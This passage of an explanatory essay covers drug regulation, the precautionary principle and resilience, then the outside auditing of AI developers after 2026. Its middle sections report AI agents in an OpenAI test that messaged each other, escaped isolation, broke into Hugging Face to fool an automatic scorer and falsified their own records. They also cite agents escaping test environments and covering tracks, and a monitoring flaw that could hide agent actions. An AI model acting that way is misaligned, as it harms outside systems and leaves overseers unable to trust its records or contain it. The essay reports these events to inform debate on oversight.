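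The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, but the control over drug testing did. Doctors had handed out samples of the drug for Merrell's trials, and the mothers of some American victims took them. Before 1962, a company could send an unapproved drug to any qualified investigator as long as the label said it was experimental, according to *Orphans in the Market*.

Kelsey could also wait for evidence because people in other countries were already taking the drug. Hooper and Henderson compare those patients to canaries in a coal mine, and see their exposure as a reason to distrust regulators who benefit from delay. A self-spreading organism calls for more caution because no country could watch from a safe distance while another tried it.

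### How many useful drugs did the law prevent?

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced under the old rules. He used the size of the drug market and spending on doctors, which together explained most of the variation in the number of new drugs between 1948 and 1962. His model predicted about 41 new compounds a year for the rest of the 1960s, but companies introduced about 16 a year.

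This fall would have benefited patients if the missing drugs had been mostly useless, but Peltzman found no clear signs that they were. For example, expert committees in Illinois and California, which chose the drugs their states' public assistance programmes would pay for, were no more likely to accept a drug from after 1962 than one from before. He concluded that the law cost consumers the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on their drug spending.

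Part of Peltzman's evidence is weaker than this suggests. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 as doubtful, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70, a drop from 20% to about 10%. He dismissed the change because chance alone would produce a drop that large 6.7% of the time, but narrowly failing a statistical test is poor evidence that nothing changed.

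Peltzman also studied only new compounds, but companies sold many more combinations of old ones, which the Association's experts criticised heavily. By 1984, the FDA's review of drugs already on sale in 1962 had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman does have a good answer for the drugs in his own sample, because Americans had wasted so little money on the doubtful ones that avoiding all of the waste would not have made up for the useful drugs they lost.

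The fall had other possible causes besides the law. Research ideas might have been running out, and thalidomide had made doctors and companies more careful regardless of the rules. Five years later, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas separated these causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* by comparing the United States with Britain, where regulation stayed looser until 1971. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. They attributed the whole British decline to causes other than regulation, which probably understates the law's effect, and still estimated that the law multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 2.3.

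Hooper and Henderson report that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each approved drug rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s. A law passed in 1962 cannot by itself explain why costs were still rising fifty years later.

Peltzman's 1973 paper did not measure whether drugs became safer, although *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* credits it with finding that they became no safer. He addressed safety in a longer 1974 study. Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2022) quotes the study's conclusion that losses from ineffective or "hastily marketed unsafe drugs" seemed trivial beside the gains from innovation.

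These studies are strong evidence that a licensing rule can leave patients much worse off. They are less useful for judging oversight of irreversible risks, because the main purpose of the 1962 law was to stop people wasting money on drugs that did not work. Doctors and patients could find out for themselves which drugs were ineffective, and the doubtful drugs in Peltzman's sample lost about 13% of their market share each year. But nobody could undo the harm thalidomide did to children. A reader can therefore agree with Peltzman about proof of effectiveness and still want an independent check for dangers of that kind. However, a patient who dies while waiting for a drug has also suffered an irreversible harm, so regulators need to justify delaying a drug as carefully as approving one.

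### Can regulators reduce the delay?

Regulators have since found ways to approve some drugs faster. More than half of the drugs the FDA approved between 1980 and 2022 had a special designation or used a faster route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. In *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2026) found that one of these programmes, for drugs with promising early results, shortened clinical development by 23% with no measurable effect on safety. Less experienced companies gained most, and trials became simpler. Older programmes mainly sped up the FDA's own review, and Chandra, Kao and colleagues noted in a 2022 presentation that several studies had linked them to more harmful side effects.

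The right amount of caution also depends on the disease. Drug trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They found that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, was between 23.9% and 27.8%, so the conventional threshold was about ten times too strict. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the conventional one was nearly twice as high as it should have been.

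Mulligan argues that any account of the FDA's costs and benefits has to include the untested treatments outside its control that people use heavily until it approves something better. He also found that rapid approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. An overseer that ignores what people will do while they wait for approval can therefore increase the danger it is trying to reduce.

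### Officials get the blame for what they allow

Newspapers print photographs of children maimed by a drug that an official approved, but when an official delays a good drug for three years, the patients who die in those years appear to have died of their disease. Often nobody knows that a drug was possible. Hooper, a consultant to drug companies, has advised managers in private meetings to give up on drugs for brain cancer, ovarian cancer and haemophilia.

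The result is the opposite of what happens with a firm that bears only part of the harm it causes. In the earlier example, a technology brings a gain of 10 in each period with probability 0.7 and otherwise a loss of 20. If people can withdraw it, starting now is worth 8 to society and waiting one period is worth 7. An official who takes full blame for the losses but gets credit for only half of the gains values starting now at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 and waiting at 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so the official will wait and society will lose 1.

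The theory of capture predicts regulators will be too lenient, while this one predicts they will be too strict. Both can be right in different fields. Thalidomide's victims were easy to identify, so approving it would have ended careers. Leaded petrol did its damage invisibly over decades, and no official could expect blame for it. Overseers are likely to be too strict about harms that people can quickly trace to a decision, and too lenient about harms that are slow or very rare, which include many irreversible ones.

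People harmed by delay can change officials' incentives by organising. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand access to experimental drugs, and in 1992 the agency set up a route for approving drugs for serious diseases on early evidence. People who might benefit from a technology that doesn't yet exist can't organise this way. An overseer could partly make up for this by publishing an estimate of what people lose from each delay, which others could dispute.

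### Risks on both sides of the precautionary principle

The weaker form of the precautionary principle, which few people object to, is only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. The stronger form treats uncertainty as a reason to act, so a developer must prove a technology safe. Sunstein (2003) sums up the attitude behind it as "better safe than sorry".

In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein objects that most decisions carry risks on all sides. Applied consistently, the strong principle would forbid "every imaginable step, including no step at all". For example, if officials refuse a nuclear power station because it might melt down, a utility may build a coal plant instead, and some of its carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries. Both choices can cause irreversible harm, so a rule against irreversible harm cannot decide between them.

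Supporters of precaution reply that the risks are seldom equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* gives the example of offshore oil drilling, where a country could avoid many wells by saving energy, at no appreciable risk. This is a fair answer wherever a safe alternative exists, but the dying patient and the country short of electricity may not have one.

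In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when people should guard against the worst case. He borrowed three conditions from John Rawls's account of when it makes sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes that nobody could accept. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic.

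His version avoids paralysis because it applies to few decisions. It doesn't apply to choosing whether to try a new cancer drug, since the patient cares a great deal about the possible gain. It would apply to a physics experiment with a realistic, unquantified chance of destroying the Earth, unless the experiment's discoveries mattered enormously. AI is hard to classify because people disagree about how much its possible gains matter. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases will not think it cautious to forgo those cures, but someone content with the present pace of medicine may.

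*There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies to Gardiner that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than a single principle does, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) questions the condition about probabilities, arguing that risk-avoidance, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes, is a better foundation for the principle than a dislike of unknown odds. On that view, an overseer could justify caution even when it knew the odds exactly.

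### Permissionless innovation

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued for the opposite presumption in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models without asking permission, and that society should deal with problems as they appear. Under this approach, the burden of proof falls on those who want to stop an innovation. He argues that officials who plan for every worst case will prevent the best outcomes. His main example is the commercial internet, where people could open an online shop or start a search engine without a licence.

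Thierer makes an exception to his presumption in favor of innovation where somebody can show a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He and supporters of oversight therefore disagree about how much evidence justifies intervening and who should supply it. His presumption works well for an online shop, which can close if it fails. Where the Collingridge dilemma applies, compelling evidence may come too late to prevent the harm.

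Users are often cautious without an overseer, which supports Thierer's argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* reports that in several fields where mistakes are dangerous, users adopt AI methods decades after their invention, largely because of safety concerns. One tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Hospitals could discover this and stop using it. Such caution protects the buyer but does little for people who never chose the product.

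### Resilience as the neglected defence

Some critics want governments to spend less effort on stopping dangerous technology and more on surviving it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They accept that slowing down "can buy valuable time", but object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake. When slow clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they ask how to redesign the trials.

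Kapoor and Narayanan argue against strict controls in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which governments can track. AI has no equally scarce ingredient, and rivals can match the best models within months. A control that depends on one chokepoint fails completely when somebody gets round it, whereas many separate defences do not all fail together.

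Kapoor and Narayanan use computer security as their model for AI. In the early days of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Companies responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders have made better use of them than attackers because defenders know their own systems. Against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

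*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides adaptation measures into those that avoid a harmful use of AI, those that defend against it and those that remedy its effects. Remedies do little about irreversible harm. A hospital can restore its records from a backup after a cyberattack, but nobody can recall a virus that has spread around the world. Defences that improve through repeated attacks also work only if people survive the early ones.

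Resilience costs money too. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but schools, hospitals and taxpayers then pay to defend against a risk that the companies profit from creating. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, which the American government does badly. They still support auditing, and they think testing a model before release could give defenders time to prepare. An overseer could therefore decide how long to delay a release based on how soon the defences will be ready.

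### Building the protection first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protection exists first. This is useful because the order in which technologies arrive can matter more than when they arrive.

Suppose biologists discover a technique that would let a small group engineer a deadly virus, and that until broad vaccines exist there is a 1% chance each year that somebody uses it. If the vaccines arrive ten years after the technique, the chance of an attack before then is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. If the gap is five years, it is 4.9%. A government could shorten the gap from ten years to five by delaying the technique, which would need an overseer with the power to stop research. It could also do so by paying to have the vaccines five years sooner, at a cost only to taxpayers.

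Speeding up protective technology can therefore partly replace slowing down dangerous technology, and an overseer should prefer to fund protection where that works. But some dangers may have no defence. Nobody has a way to protect a city from a nearby nuclear explosion, so if anyone could make a bomb at home, no amount of spending would produce a defence in time. Many technologies are also both protective and dangerous. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help attackers or defenders, depending on who runs it first, and some vaccine research involves handling or altering the virus it is meant to stop. Developers have an interest in describing their own product as protective, so choosing what to speed up also needs an impartial judge.

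### When controls outlast their purpose

Oversight can be hard to undo, even though legislators can in principle repeal any law, partly because rules create beneficiaries. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies after 1962. Peltzman doubted that the 1962 drug law worked as a cartel for drug companies, since he found no sign that they had gained from it overall, but the large ones may still have lost less than their smaller rivals. A company that has spent billions of dollars meeting a standard has a reason to defend it, and the firms that never started because of it have no lobbyists to oppose it. American regulators decided which airlines could fly which routes, and admitted no new major airline, from 1938 until Congress ended the system in 1978.

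Controls that governments adopt in an emergency can also last or grow. Kapoor and Narayanan compare two cases. Terrorist attacks using dynamite, which was then a new invention, helped start a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance. In the 1990s the American government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive decisions later removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. These rules ended because the people they restricted could sue and had a prosperous industry on their side. An overseer is easier to remove where courts, voters and the press stay independent of it.

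Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis raises a much larger danger. It holds that continued invention will probably bring devastation unless people govern the world very differently. He thinks stability might require police who can stop any small group before it acts, and a global authority that can make states cooperate on their own security. As an extreme illustration, he imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while officials watch recordings that software flags as suspicious. Bostrom does not recommend this. He warns that such surveillance could help a despotic government entrench itself, and that even a system built but left switched off might later be switched on.

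How much oversight is necessary depends on how many people could cause the harm. Inspectors need to visit only a handful of companies if no one else can train the most capable AI models, but they would have to know what is on everybody's laptop if anyone with a laptop could do the same damage. Supporters of oversight can see this as a reason to start while the number is small. Kapoor and Narayanan draw the opposite conclusion, because they expect each control to fail as models spread and governments to respond with a stricter one, such as licences for every release or limits on where researchers may travel.

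A single global authority would also remove the comparisons that could reveal its mistakes. Economists could estimate the cost of the 1962 drug law because Britain had different rules. If one body had regulated medicines in every country, they would have had no comparison, and patients could not have gone elsewhere for treatment. An authority confined to a few irreversible risks would do less damage of this kind than one that regulated technology in general. An expiry date would also help, because legislators would have to vote to keep the authority rather than find a majority to abolish it. However, a dangerous technology may still be dangerous when the authority expires.

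### A break-even calculation

Suppose oversight delays a technology, and the delay costs 0.5% of a year's world output of $100 trillion, or $0.5 trillion. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost ten years' output, or $1,000 trillion. Oversight is then worth the delay if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than 0.5/1,000, or 1 in 2,000.

In general, let c be the cost of oversight as a share of one year's output, let k be the cost of the catastrophe in years of output, and let Δp be the reduction in its probability. Oversight pays when

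Δp > c/k.

The table gives the smallest worthwhile reduction for several values of c and k.

| Cost of oversight | Catastrophe costs 1 year's output | 10 years' output | 100 years' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of a year's output | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |

The answer varies by a factor of 10,000 across the table, and most of the table's values are defensible. Even the cost of a short delay is uncertain. If a technology would add half a percentage point to growth for twenty years, a one-year delay leaves output about 0.5% lower in each of those years. The total cost is then 10% of a year's output, and oversight has to lower the probability by 1 in 100.

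Nobody knows Δp well either. An overseer can't remove more risk than there is, so if the probability of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, even a perfect overseer would fail the 1 in 2,000 test. If it was 1 in 20, an overseer who caught one dangerous project in a hundred would just pass. Experts' estimates for AI span an even wider range. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises such estimates for looking precise while depending on assumptions that few people examine, and recommends studying the particular ways a disaster could happen. This is good advice for overseers too, because testing whether a safeguard blocks one route to disaster is much easier than testing an overall probability.

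The calculation also leaves out harm that the overseer might do. If a global authority had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a lasting tyranny as bad as the catastrophe, it would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point to offset that risk, even before counting the harm from delay. Counting only lost output also understates the harm of human extinction and the harm of delay to a patient who dies waiting for a treatment.

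Oversight that causes no delay is far easier to justify. A $10 million inspection of one laboratory would be worth its cost if it lowered the probability of a $1,000 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100 million. However, nobody could measure an effect that small, so someone could use the same calculation to justify almost any inspection, including a useless one.

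## How are AI developers checked by outsiders today?

Frontier AI developers still write most of their own safety rules. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify, measure and reduce the risk that their models cause a catastrophe. A framework typically lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes what the company will do if a model acquires one of them. The company itself usually decides whether a model has done so.

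In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have scored far higher by adopting practices already in use, even though low scores are natural in a young field.

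Many of the commitments were vague. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and outsiders could not measure terms such as "severe." Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" when describing major steps such as pausing development. Several measured the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. If all companies do this, safety standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

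Stelling and colleagues found mechanisms for independent oversight "largely absent" at the twelve AI companies they assessed. Only Anthropic gave a detailed description of a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven of the companies scored zero on internal audit. Risk officers and internal auditors are company employees, so relying on them would be self-regulation even if every company had them.

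The scores rate policy documents, not conduct, so a careless company with a well-written policy might score higher than a careful one with a vague policy. Siméon Campos, one of the study's co-authors, also helped create the benchmark. But the study includes the reasoning for each of its 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees with a score can check it.

### AI agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It had tried to seal the agents off from the internet and from each other. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

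OpenAI did not notice for about a week that its own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the hackers had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that the hackers were its own agents.

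Other companies had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Meta reported a smaller incident. In May, METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, had described 44 incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some had escaped test environments, and some had tried to cover their tracks. The industry therefore already had evidence of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, although the attack was unusual in its scale.

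### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents could already produce answers to the test, and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' main reason for breaking in.

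OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, including the dates it covered. These ended on 13 July and so excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own computers. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thinks the break-in is probably more important for judging the incident's severity, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR states at the start of its report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

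The three investigators also had little time. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, said they learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. They would have missed this if they had stopped after the original two days.

The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work. To read them all in six days, three people would each have had to read about 70 a day, so the investigators gave much of the reading to AI models. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said these models were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning.

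METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its investigators also knew that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they wrote that this had affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating the text. They stood by their conclusions. This is a mild form of the dependence that can lead to capture, and readers know about it only because METR chose to disclose it.

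### Could people undo the damage?

Engineers can repair much of the damage from a break-in like this one by rebuilding servers and replacing stolen passwords, but they can't recall copied data. The agents obtained data from Hugging Face and exposed some of OpenAI's internal data on the public internet.

The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it checked. Investigators need an accurate record to learn from a mistake, and an agent that could rewrite its whole record would leave them without one.

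After the attack, OpenAI tightened its monitoring and the isolation of its tests. People learned from a mistake, which supports those who prefer to deal with problems as they appear. But Stelling and colleagues point out that an irreversible AI disaster would leave no such opportunity to learn. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator's personal essay in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and suggests it might be the last.

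The attack wound down within days, after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI had not yet discovered the break-in, and METR did not know why so many runs had ended then, so this isn't good evidence that OpenAI could have stopped the agents whenever it wanted. If the agents had instead copied a powerful model's weights to outside computers, a week would have been more than enough time for the loss to become permanent.

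Researchers told Axios that stronger security controls alone would not stop similar incidents as AI agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic responded to the summer's incidents by promising to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Leaders of Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators.

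The White House accord of 29 September, signed by leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, has four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify test methods. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, the arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat.

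A former official reviewed the accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The official had helped negotiate binding agreements for the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. The accord uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards.

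The accord also leaves out some developers. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. But the accord had some effect. When OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators seven weeks later, it said they supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

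### What would make an embedded evaluator credible?

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators and research groups, published an open letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues against strict controls on AI. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

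- Developers do not own or govern the evaluators, do no other significant business with them, and do not make any payment depend on the findings.
- Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may remove information only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
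- Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding is secure even if they reach them.
- Evaluators have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

The five conditions concern how much evaluators can find out and publish. Even an evaluator who met all of them could not stop a developer from training or releasing a model, so the effect of a negative report would depend on the company's board, customers, courts and regulators. The signatories accept that embedded evaluation only complements wider oversight.

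### What did OpenAI agree to in November?

In a small pilot between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was published. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its safeguards for released products, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

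In three weeks, two outside evaluators with fairly deep access found weaknesses that the company's staff had missed or not yet fixed. This is some of the best evidence so far that outside evaluators can help, though it cannot show how many flaws the two missed.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The first three in the table test AI systems or study their inner workings, and Transluce builds tools for examining models and their evaluations.

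| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, on agreed models, periods and questions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One run, which is less than METR had proposed to study |
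| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's terms with Apollo, one of its evaluators, let it withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because the information is unfavourable. Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. It can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence published with them. Readers may therefore learn that Apollo found a problem without being able to judge how strong the evidence was.

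Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something or redacts it, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. A company faces some consequences when it has to refuse openly, so this is better than the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

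Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise rather than with the pilot. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says that only two of the four evaluators really seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the staff's internal messages on Slack. Evaluators who can ask only agreed questions will seldom learn that they should have asked different ones. Von Arx thinks conversations with staff matter because employees can tell outsiders what they have overlooked.

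Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily. But he argued that they fall well short of the promise, and that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce may come closest, since it and OpenAI intend to run a second assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

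OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It is right that no standards exist, though the Forum's letter had proposed minimum standards two months earlier. It will be easy to check whether the relationships deepen, because the four agreements are short-term and OpenAI will soon have to decide what replaces them.

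### Three dismissals

In early October, after the promise but before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He said the company gave him this reason only orally and without details. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, and believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In an open letter, the three warned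 that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It added that they had committed a significant breach of trust beyond anything in their letter, but did not describe it. In its full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also said that it agreed with the letter on the need to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and that it was still committed to embedded evaluators.

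People outside the company cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has the evidence and says that it keeps employment matters private. Its silence could protect the three or protect OpenAI. Leaks are a plausible concern, since an evaluator who works with several developers could carry one company's secrets to another. But whichever account is true, the dismissals also give other employees a reason to say as little as possible to evaluators. The Forum's letter would protect evaluators from retaliation, but its fourth condition doesn't extend that protection to the employees who talk to them. Evaluators could therefore have permission to interview everybody and still learn little if employees are afraid to answer.

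Korbak said in November that the new agreements confirmed his fear that OpenAI is quietly withdrawing from a promise it regrets. The agreements did include METR, which he had worried OpenAI might drop.

### How do these arrangements compare with a proper audit?

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly concern a particular system. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues put the best practice of January 2026 at level one. They wanted the leading developers to reach level two soon, where auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the organisation. They thought levels three and four were not yet feasible.

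OpenAI's November agreements combine features of the first two levels. The evaluators will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, which is far more than outsiders usually get. But each evaluator will examine only an agreed part of the company's work.

The proposed safeguards for independence are harder to meet:

- Auditors and developers would disclose their financial relationships.
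- Standard terms would prevent a company from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- People would have to wait for a time before moving from a developer to an auditor, or the other way.
- Payment would depend less on the company under audit. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on how to arrange this.

OpenAI selected its four evaluators and negotiated with each of them, so the process would have let it avoid a stricter one. To its credit, it chose METR, whose report had embarrassed it in August, but the next company to select its own evaluators might choose differently.

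Financial auditing also has rules about dependence on one client. In the European Union, an auditor of a listed company must discuss threats to its independence with that company's audit committee if the company has supplied more than 15% of the auditor's fees for three years in a row. An AI auditor whose only income was equal fees from developers would need at least seven of them as clients to keep each one's share below 15%. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. An auditor specializing in frontier AI would therefore struggle to stay below the threshold, however honest it was. It could reduce its dependence by taking other work, accepting grants or drawing on a common fund to which all developers contribute.

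Some of the people who wrote these proposals work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including Apollo, METR and Transluce. They know the work well, but they would also benefit if audits became standard. Their paper recommends a separate body to check the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation, which would partly address this conflict of interest.

### Do evaluators share the industry's money and people?

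Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies technology and society, thinks the problem extends beyond contracts. His paper *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces the links between AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve member organisations. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. Much of the charitable money comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that has spent heavily on preventing human extinction. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI, for a research centre with effective altruist funding and for a charity in the movement.

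He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that judged those companies. He also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment less, and thinks the answer is probably yes. He expects evaluators to reply that donors have given their shares to charity, or that former employees have sold theirs, but he says he objects to the structure and how it looks, not to anyone's motives.

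The evaluators have rules that address part of this. METR accepts no payment from companies for its assessments. Apollo Research bars staff from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest, and refuses work that would lead to misrepresentation of its results. Neither these rules nor the Forum's five conditions cover a donor who made a fortune from an AI company.

Bak-Coleman's map shows connections, but it doesn't show that any evaluator softened a finding because of them. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack was detailed and unflattering, which is some evidence against simple capture. It is also unclear which way any bias would run. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer gentle findings about Anthropic, while a donor who fears extinction might prefer alarming findings about every developer. Rather than cancelling out, these pressures could lead evaluators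 to exaggerate distant dangers and neglect ordinary ones, or to treat the more safety-minded companies too kindly.

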